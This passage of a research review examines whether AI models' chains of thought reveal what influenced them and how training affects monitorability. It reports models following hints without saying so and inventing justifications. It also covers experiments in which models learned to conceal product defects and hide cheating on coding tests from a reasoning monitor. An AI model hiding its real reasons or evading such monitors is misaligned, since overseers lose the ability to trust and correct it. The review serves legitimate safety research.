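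mention rate = switches to C that mention the hint / all switches to C

The test counts only cases in which the model followed the hint, so the rate doesn't show how often a model mentions a hint it rejects.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the right answers in a pattern. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned the biases in their reasoning.

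In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Some hints were meant to look improper, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

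Chen and colleagues thought a model might mention hints more often if it relied more on its chain of thought. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, rewarding only the results. The mention rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. (Training can also change what a model writes in other ways.)

A further experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often made up arguments for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the model's reasoning switched abruptly from the correct answer to the hinted one without justification.

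Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages describe the systems of early 2025. The questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that a model might find it harder to leave out its real reasons on a harder task. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary models do.

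### In the reasoning but not in the answer

Not all models have low mention rates. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

A companion study, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, checked the chain of thought and the final answer separately. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared as follows:

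| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which did best when judges read its reasoning, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases.

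Some of this reasoning contains an explicit conflict. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out that the answer was A, noted that the leaked answer key gave C, and decided to "go with C". Its final answer was just the letter. Most omissions by the models with the largest gaps were also in one-letter answers, which are weak evidence of concealment because they leave no room to mention a hint. A few omissions look more deliberate. For example, DeepSeek R1 gave a medical reason for option B in its chain of thought, then justified D in its answer with an argument that had not appeared in its reasoning.

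Young detected mentions by searching for words such as "professor", "source" and "pattern". These are more likely to turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer, so length may explain part of the gap. A keyword can also appear without the model acknowledging the hint's influence. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the search found a keyword somewhere in about 98% of cases, but a judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in only 54%. Young cautions that the two methods may measure different things.

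Conflict may sometimes lead a model to mention what influenced it. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A harmful hint is more likely to conflict with the model's reasoning, which gives the model a discrepancy to write about.

### Asking the model afterwards

An overseer who suspects an omission can ask the model about it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried this with 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 ordinary trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, they confirmed noticing a hint 99.4% of the time.

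Mehta's evidence that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them is weaker than it looks. The 20.7% covers all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. If the tag didn't affect its answer, leaving it out was not unfaithful. The follow-up question was also leading, and the model could reread the original question before replying. In a separate test, Mehta told models to check for hints when there were none, and in 68% of trials they reported one.

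The most important cases are those where a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta counted 382 of these and recorded that, when asked, the model admitted it in only 65 and denied it in 317. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.4% of follow-up replies that confirmed noticing a hint, which leaves only about 33 in the whole main experiment that did not. Perhaps in many of the 317 cases the model confirmed noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced the answer.

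When Mehta instructed models to report any hints before answering, they mentioned far more of them. But in one experiment, their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of wrong hints they followed rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Writing about a hint may have strengthened its influence. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they mentioned hints.

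Even when the influence is already in a model's chain of thought, its later explanation may leave it out. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein almost always appeared. They then planted a sentence in the model's own reasoning that told it to leave Einstein out, either for an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or for a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). Across 50 such questions, the expected item now appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason. Hao and colleagues then asked why it was missing. The models gave the planted reason this often:

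| Model | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

These rates may be a little low, because the question seems to have followed every list, even those that still contained the item. Otherwise, the models usually made up a respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

Šekrst compares a model's written reasoning with the explanations of split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed the word "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain. The patient got up and walked. The left half, which controls speech and hadn't seen the word, produced a fluent explanation. The comparison with a planted sentence is imperfect, because the patient's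 speaking half had no access to the real cause. At least some of the models could still read the planted sentence, since they described it when they gave the true reason.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

A model's text can also leave out influences that come from training. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such influences using 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and the same question with the places swapped. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction.

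Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions about the locations of the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model compared hemispheres and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Someone who read only one reply might not suspect that the model applied a different standard to the reversed question.

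Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. Newer models have since replaced all three.

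Probes could partly predict the leaning from activations recorded before the model started reasoning. This suggests that the model sometimes builds an argument for an answer it was already likely to give. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts the model recalls. The reasoning in each reply might then accurately describe how the model reached its answer, even though the two replies contradict each other.

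### When memory and the prompt disagree

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes a test closer to the travel brochure example. Models were given 200 factual questions, each with a document that named a wrong answer. Half the questions were about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, measured by Wikipedia page views. The eight models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each tested with reasoning on and off.

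The obscure questions came in two main versions. In one, the conversation contained the model's earlier answer, and the user then reported finding a source with a different answer. In the other, the prompt included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. Both versions included instructions to reason step by step, rate confidence from 1 to 5 and then give a final answer.

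In 71 cases, the same model followed the document in one version and gave the correct answer in the other. These are good candidates for a real conflict, because the model could produce either answer. If the written reasoning reflected what decided between them, the two texts should differ. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then used a small language model to score how similar the texts were in meaning, with 1 as the highest possible score:

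| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

When two answers were opposite, the reasoning behind them was 96% as similar as when the answers matched. For example, one question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer described in the document as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted that description in one version and rejected it in the other. In both, it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who helped discover Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught guitar, and it rated its confidence at 4.

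Jeripity Venkata concludes that when a model faces this kind of conflict, most of its chain of thought displays knowledge and stays much the same whichever answer the model gives. A monitor who reads the chain of thought will therefore learn little about why the model gave one answer rather than the other.

The conflict still shows in both texts about Seki. Claude wrote in the first that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and in the second that the claim didn't match what it knew. The phrases removed before the comparison are also ones that a model would naturally use to state a conflict. If two texts share nine sentences of biography and disagree in the tenth, a similarity score would hardly reflect the difference, even though an overseer needs the tenth sentence most.

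The two versions also gave the model different instructions, which may explain many of the changed answers. An overseer who has the prompt can read those instructions even if the model never mentions them.

GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably along with its answer. When the user reported finding a source, it tended to state specific facts, such as a person's birthplace in Norway. When told to use its own knowledge, it tended to write that it had none. This result comes from only 12 pairs, and other models contributed as few as three.

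The models' confidence ratings contained a little information that their arguments didn't. On obscure questions, models gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, though this explained only about 2% of the variation. The average rating was 2.98 when they followed the document and 4.42 when they gave the correct answer. A low rating is poor evidence of a conflict, because a model that knows nothing about an obscure film should also have low confidence. Claude's ratings varied the most but were almost unrelated overall to its decisions, partly because it often followed the document with high confidence even when told to use its own knowledge.

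Sometimes the disagreement was hidden by invented facts. One document gave the location of The Hague as Douglas County, and Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Nebraska, though no such village exists. Jeripity Venkata's detector flagged claims of independent knowledge like this in 15% of the cases where Llama followed the document, although manual checks suggest the true rate is about 9%. Open contradictions were much rarer. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, he confirmed only one in which the model had concluded in its reasoning that the document was wrong.

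In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether models disclose this kind of conflict. Their November study used newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept only questions that all five models could reliably answer without help, and had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

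In a multiple-choice test, models were given a document that contradicted what they knew and had to justify their answers in a few sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the contradiction. On most sets of questions, the models adopted the document's answer more than half the time. When a model mentioned the contradiction, it was much more likely to keep the correct answer, so a reader is less likely to see a warning when the document has changed the answer.

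Luo and colleagues call the most common failure "silent adoption" and describe it as the model never registering a conflict. The text can't establish that, because a model that registered the conflict but didn't mention it would write the same thing. There may also have been no effective conflict, in Tang and colleagues' sense, if the model simply accepted what the document said.

Gemini and the two open-weight models pointed out the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, which fits Young's findings. Claude pointed it out more often in its justifications, perhaps because customers receive a summary of its reasoning that sometimes leaves the conflict out.

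In a second test, the models had to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. They almost always flagged the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors a person is also least likely to spot unaided. However, the models themselves rated plausibility, and they occasionally reported a conflict even when the document was correct.

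### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test labels reasoning unfaithful when it is only incomplete, meaning that it leaves something out but does not misrepresent how the model reached its answer. They ran two other tests on reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, and in the other, they trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. Both tests checked whether the model's answer changed. In some models, more than half of the texts that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by at least one of these measures.

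These tests show that the written reasoning mattered, but not that it was accurate. A model that invents an argument for a wrong answer and then relies on that argument would pass the first test too.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument comes from the repeated samples described earlier, in which a model that omitted the professor's opinion in one run sometimes mentioned it in another. They think the opinion usually influences the reasoning in every run, whether or not the model mentions it. They concede that, in any single case, the model might have reasoned faithfully only in the runs that mention it.

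They found some signs of the hint in the activations even when the text didn't mention it. They applied the logit lens to reasoning that contained neither "Stanford" nor "professor", and at some positions such words were among the five most likely candidates at an intermediate layer. This often happened near "however" or at the start of a numbered step, where the reasoning was about to change direction.

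A hint could therefore affect the reasoning by nudging many small choices, even if the model conceals nothing. Suppose a model makes 21 points before it answers, then picks the option with more points in its favour. Without a hint, each point is equally likely to favour A or C. If a hint raises the chance that a point favours C from 50% to 60%, the chance that the model answers C rises from 50% to about 83%. Each point could be true and relevant, and the model could reach its answer without mentioning the hint.

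Even an ideal reader would learn little from one such text. If 13 of the 21 points favour C, the text is

1.2^13 × 0.8^8 ≈ 1.8

times as likely with the hint as without it. The brochure could work in the same way, by making the model slightly more likely to bring up Nairobi's flight connections than Tanzania's.

Some experimental evidence supports this account. Researchers took reasoning in which a small model related to DeepSeek R1 had followed a hint without mentioning it, and copied the beginning into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, as expected if the influence built up gradually. Stronger models asked to find the flaw in such reasoning often agreed with it, although they could easily answer the original question on its own. The influenced reasoning also contained fewer words that signal hesitation, such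 as "wait" and "maybe".

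## How training changes what the reasoning text reveals

A hint in a prompt can influence many small choices in one piece of reasoning. Training changes the model's weights, so it affects everything the model writes afterwards. Developers train reasoning models mainly to get good results, and changes in what the reasoning reveals are often a side effect.

### Rewards aimed at the answer

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program or another model scores each result. Training then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely. Leaving out some refinements, each attempt moves the weights θ in proportion to

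(R − R̄) × Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here R is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the average reward for the same prompt, and the part after the Σ is the direction that makes the token y_t more likely. The sum covers the chain of thought as well as the answer. If a model remarks that the travel brochure is wrong and then books the right flight, the remark gets credit for the result whether or not it helped.

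If a remark in the chain of thought makes no difference to the result, the credit and blame it receives over many attempts should roughly cancel out. Rewarding results therefore doesn't necessarily remove such remarks, but it doesn't preserve them either. *Monitorability Is Trainable* treats this as a transfer problem, because training shapes the chain of thought to produce high-scoring outputs and a monitor then uses it for a different job.

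The early evidence was fairly reassuring. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on results, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate then levelled off. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use.

A reward on the final answer can still change the reasoning in a particular direction. Suppose graders mark down itineraries that don't settle on one of two countries. Reasoning that dwells on the disagreement will tend to lead to such itineraries, so its tokens lose reward too. The model also uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so if it learns to leave "on the other hand" out of its answers, it may start leaving it out of its reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which supervising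 only the output produced obscured reasoning, even on tasks the model hadn't trained on. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can remove evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

### Pressure to be brief

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so some developers reward models for keeping it short. Models can then easily drop a sentence about a rejected alternative, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

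*Monitorability Is Trainable* measured how rewarding shorter reasoning, as long as the answer was correct, affected gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought. Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output). The combined score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. After 200 training steps, the average score on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48, and the reasoning had shrunk from about 71 sentences to 24.

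That is a small loss for cutting two-thirds of the text. But the rating covers only the reasoning needed to reach the output, which may not include a conflict the model settled early, so a text could score 4 without mentioning the brochure.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also shorter than its predecessor's. OpenAI found that most of the drop in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length from the two models. OpenAI doesn't attribute the shorter reasoning to a length penalty, and a more capable model may need to write less.

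But length doesn't explain everything. On coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. When health questions included a patient's opinion, it shifted Astra's answers, but even Astra's longer reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Its final answers, however, more often acknowledged using the opinion than Sol's did. So the reasoning and the answer can change in opposite directions, even though the same weights produce both.

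### Learning from other models' text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass on habits of reasoning along with the content. If the older model's written reasoning is tidy and rarely backtracks, the new model may learn to write that way even if its own computation is less settled.

Training documents can also change a model's reasoning through what they describe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reproduces an experiment by Haskins and colleagues in which gpt-oss-120b played a customer-support agent. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects. They then trained it on documents describing a monitor that read its chain of thought and would have it shut down if it caught the model reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and the training did not reward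 or penalize the chain of thought. The model nevertheless kept denying defects, and its concealment became harder to detect from its reasoning.

These documents were written to produce a particular effect, so ordinary training data might not have the same effect. But there is now plenty of public writing about how companies monitor their models' reasoning, and a model could learn from that too.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

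If a model can shape its chain of thought on request, it might also be able to keep something out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced CoT-Control, a test of how well models follow such requests. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain relevant words, or adding a given word to every sentence. CoT controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

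The 13 models in the March study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning was harder to control. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. In one small model, reinforcement learning on maths cut the score to less than a tenth of its earlier value.

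Early signs suggested that these low scores might not last. In April, METR (2026) trained open-source reasoning models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. The examples came from a different test, but the models' scores on CoT-Control also rose meaningfully. The March range also did not include at least one strong performer. Cheng (2026) says in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has greater control over its reasoning than any current model, and that this went unnoticed at its release because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

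By September, OpenAI's own models had changed a great deal. Because length matters so much, OpenAI compared them on chains of thought of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the scores were:

| Model | CoT controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

One of OpenAI's examples shows the difference. The models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 deliberated over the "weird constraint" and then reasoned about the question anyway. Sol did the same more briefly. Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

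The two older models' reasoning shows a conflict between the instruction and their habit of working on the problem, but Astra's does not. Astra may have learned the instruction so well that nothing competed with it, or the conflict may still have occurred but no longer appeared in the text. The description of the mug is consistent with both explanations.

The example is also limited because recalling who the official was takes very little reasoning. Astra could therefore fill its reasoning text with anything, which it apparently can't do on problems that need written reasoning.

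### What OpenAI can and can't explain

OpenAI reports that Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its earlier models. The company is "fairly confident" that no significant reward acted directly on the chain of thought, and "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the difference. It also found that controllability rose along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning.

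That correlation doesn't show which caused which. A model that needs its chain of thought less can vary what it writes there more freely, so a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning could give it more control over that text. But more capable models are also better at following instructions in general, which could give them more control over their chain of thought even on problems where they still need it.

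It also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning lowered controllability in the March experiment and raised it in Astra. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer, and longer reasoning is harder to control, which might explain some of the drop in March. Length can't explain why Astra's reasoning was more controllable than Sol's at the same length. In September, OpenAI was still investigating the causes and whether it could reverse the increase in future models.

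In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and data generated by other models. Its two proxies for monitorability were how much a model can do without a chain of thought (CoT), which the no-CoT time horizon also measures, and CoT controllability.

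Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t) )

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post from December, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. This is awkward for developers because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity.

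Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that as models become more intelligent, their chains of thought will become harder to monitor. Taylor and colleagues report that many properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. Success without written reasoning shows what a model could leave out, but the model may still write it down by habit. Controllability has a similar problem, since the instructions come from the user and many concern only style. In another of OpenAI's examples, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and lowercase letters. This counts as control, but a reader can still follow the calculation. A low controllability score doesn't prove safety either. OpenAI pointed out in March that the ideal test would use models that naturally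 pursue misaligned goals, and that monitorability could decline for other reasons even if controllability stayed low.

Neither proxy measures how much of its reasoning a model habitually writes out, which matters most for conflicts that take only a step or two. *Monitorability Is Trainable* gives Gemini 4 Argon as an example of how this habit can differ from ability, because it generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when told to.

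### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

If training can make reasoning less revealing by accident, it might also make it more revealing on purpose. The method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a chain of thought for how much it tells a reader about the output that follows. In the notation of information theory, it tries to increase

I(O; Z | X)

which is the information that the chain of thought Z gives about the output O, beyond what the prompt X already gives. If every chain of thought for a prompt leads to the same output, this is zero.

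To estimate it, the researchers have the model produce n chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. They then calculate how likely each output would be after each of the chains of thought. The reward for pair i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the others. Training concentrates on the least informative examples, so the model can't do well just by improving texts that were already clear.

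A model could cheat by inventing a private code, like the choice between "a" and "an" in Gwern's thought experiment. To discourage this, the method penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

The researchers tried the method on three models with degraded reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning had been shortened, the method recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well in this case.

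The second was a small coding model that had learned to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor. The third was the customer-support agent that denied defects. Both improved considerably:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that pass only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: programs that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
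| Support: replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: replies that disclose a defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Support: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

False alarms in the coding test rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, since the monitor caught just 3.9% of cheating by a version trained only to write at about the same length. After the successful training, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating.

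Results like these can arise in two ways. In what the paper calls revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now exposes what it is doing. In replacement, the model shifts to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. The coding model's programs improved mainly through replacement, because the model began writing reasoning that it already knew how to turn into correct code. The remaining cheating was also easier to detect, which is more consistent with revelation.

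Training a model to stop cheating helps people who want working code, but the resulting change in its reasoning is poor evidence about internal conflicts. The new reasoning doesn't reveal what competed inside the old model, or whether some inclination to cheat survives without affecting the output.

The reward also depends on the output the model gives, not on those it nearly gave. Suppose one chain of thought makes "Tanzania" 99% likely and another for the same prompt makes "Kenya" 99% likely. With a one-token answer, the first chain earns an average reward of about 0.64. If it instead left "Tanzania" at 60% and "Kenya" at 40%, its average reward would be less than 0.2. A model can earn the full reward whether it describes the conflict and then settles it firmly or never mentions it.

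One result suggests that this worry applies in practice. The researchers also trained a model whose reasoning had not been degraded, and tested whether a monitor could read the first part of its reasoning and predict if it would answer a harmful request safely. On one benchmark, the monitor's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The researchers attribute such improvements partly to fewer cases where the model planned to comply and then gave a safe answer.

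Those abandoned plans misled monitors trying to predict the answer, but they may have been the best available evidence of conflict, since a struggle between complying and refusing could produce a plan to comply followed by a refusal. The training may have reduced the conflict itself. The balanced accuracy of a probe predicting the answer from the activations also rose, from 71.4% to 80.2%. The model might have been settling on an answer earlier, or the same information might equally have become easier for the probe to detect.

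It is also uncertain how long the gains last. The researchers say further work must test whether the gains survive more training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI described a more direct approach in December 2025. After a model gives its answer, it writes a confession, a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that took a shortcut loses no reward by admitting it. OpenAI mentions confessions and activation monitoring as possible ways to keep its models monitorable without relying only on the chain of thought.

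A confession can be useful even if the chain of thought left something out. But training a model to confess depends on a grader who can tell whether the confession is true. If a model confesses to writing code that only passes the visible tests, the grader can check the code. But if it confesses that it was torn between deleting a log and keeping it, the grader can't check that against the log or the transcript. The grader can then reward only what sounds plausible, and a model could learn to sound plausible by learning how people usually describe a dilemma.

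Training can teach a model the habit of restarting its answers without the ability behind it, as McKenzie and colleagues found with a small model. Training a model to report conflicts more often can also make each report weaker evidence. Suppose that before training, a model reports a conflict in 20% of cases where there is one and 5% of cases where there isn't. A report then multiplies the odds of a conflict by 20/5, or 4. If training raises those rates to 90% and 60%, the model catches far more conflicts, but its rate of false reports grows by a larger factor, so a report multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

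Graders could avoid part of the problem by planting the conflicts. They could pick questions that a model reliably answers correctly, add a false document to half of the prompts, and reward the model for reporting a disagreement only when there is one. That would penalise reporting conflicts indiscriminately. But the model could learn to compare the document with facts from its training and report the mismatch, whether or not the two had competed to determine its answer. Finding out whether they had competed would take an injection experiment like the ones described earlier.

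## What a monitor can conclude from the text

How much a monitor can conclude from finding no sign of conflict in a model's text depends on how often the model's conflicts show in what it writes. In a made-up example, a model writes 1,000 texts and has an internal conflict while writing 100 of them. Signs of the conflict appear in 25 of those 100, and similar signs appear by chance in 9 of the other 900.

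| | Text shows signs | Text is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 25 | 75 |
| No conflict | 9 | 891 |

A monitor that knows these rates starts with a 10% probability of conflict. After reading a clean text, it should lower that to

75 / (75 + 891) ≈ 7.8%

which is hardly a change. If signs appeared in 95 of the 100 conflicts, only five conflicts would be left among the clean texts, and the probability would fall to 5 / (5 + 891), or about 0.6%. The presence of signs is much stronger evidence than their absence in the first case. It raises the probability of a conflict to 74%, and in the second case to 91%.

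So a clean text is reassuring only if it comes from a model that usually shows its conflicts. In the hint tests described earlier, one model mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time and another about 90%. A hint isn't a conflict, but models could differ just as much in how often they show conflicts. The chance of conflict before reading the text also matters, and a monitor rarely has a good estimate of it. If a model showed its conflicts 25% of the time and was conflicted in half of all texts, a clean text would still leave a 43% chance of conflict.

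Whether 7.8% is low enough depends on what the model is doing. AISI points out that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and the stakes are higher. A 7.8% chance would hardly matter for a travel itinerary, but it might justify sending the case to a person if the agent can delete a company's backups.

### Tests where someone knows the truth

To measure such rates, researchers need cases where they know the truth without relying on the text. Guan and colleagues built a set of tests from such cases, and OpenAI used it to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, the model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. OpenAI checks the monitor's answer against a grader's label.

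In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the model's answer. A process test uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome test, researchers measure a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

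The travel brochure would suit an intervention test. Researchers would ask the question with and without the brochure, compare the answers over many runs, and check whether the monitor could tell from the text that the brochure had an effect. They would still miss any conflict that the brochure caused without changing the answers. None of the three kinds of test measures conflict directly.

The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. It is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how much a clean text lowers the probability of a conflict. The first monitor in the illustration catches 25% of conflicts and passes 99% of the other texts, so it scores 0.25 × 0.99, or about 0.25. A coin flip would score about the same (0.5 × 0.5). But an alarm from this monitor raises the probability of a conflict from 10% to 74%, while an alarm from a coin flip would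 leave it at 10%. Interpreting either an alarm or a clean text therefore requires knowing the two rates separately.

### Astra and Sol on these tests

OpenAI ran the monitor with three views of the model's work: the chain of thought alone, the actions and final outputs alone, and everything together. These tests were non-adversarial, meaning OpenAI did nothing to encourage the model to evade the monitor.

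The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when it saw only the chain of thought, but better on Astra when it saw only the actions and outputs. When it saw everything, it again did worse on Astra at most lengths. Astra's actions became somewhat easier to interpret, but its reasoning became harder to interpret by a larger amount. This makes sense of the combined result if the chain of thought usually reveals more than the actions do, and in these tests monitors that could read it did much better than monitors that couldn't.

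As described earlier, most of the loss came from chains of thought that were shorter or empty. At medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower on almost every test. An empty chain of thought contains no sign of conflict because it has no text in which one could appear. Unless empty chains are more or less common when the model is conflicted, a monitor that reads only the reasoning should leave its estimated chance of conflict at 10% when the chain is empty.

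Astra's better action-only score is only partly good news. On a set of encoded science questions, as on the health questions mentioned earlier, Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often than Sol's, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement. In another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less well. On two more tests, the difference in scores came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

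The monitor was also GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may understand its own style of reasoning more easily than Astra's. If so, the tests exaggerate the gap between the two models. Some results may also rest on very few cases, since OpenAI required only three positive instances to report an outcome test.

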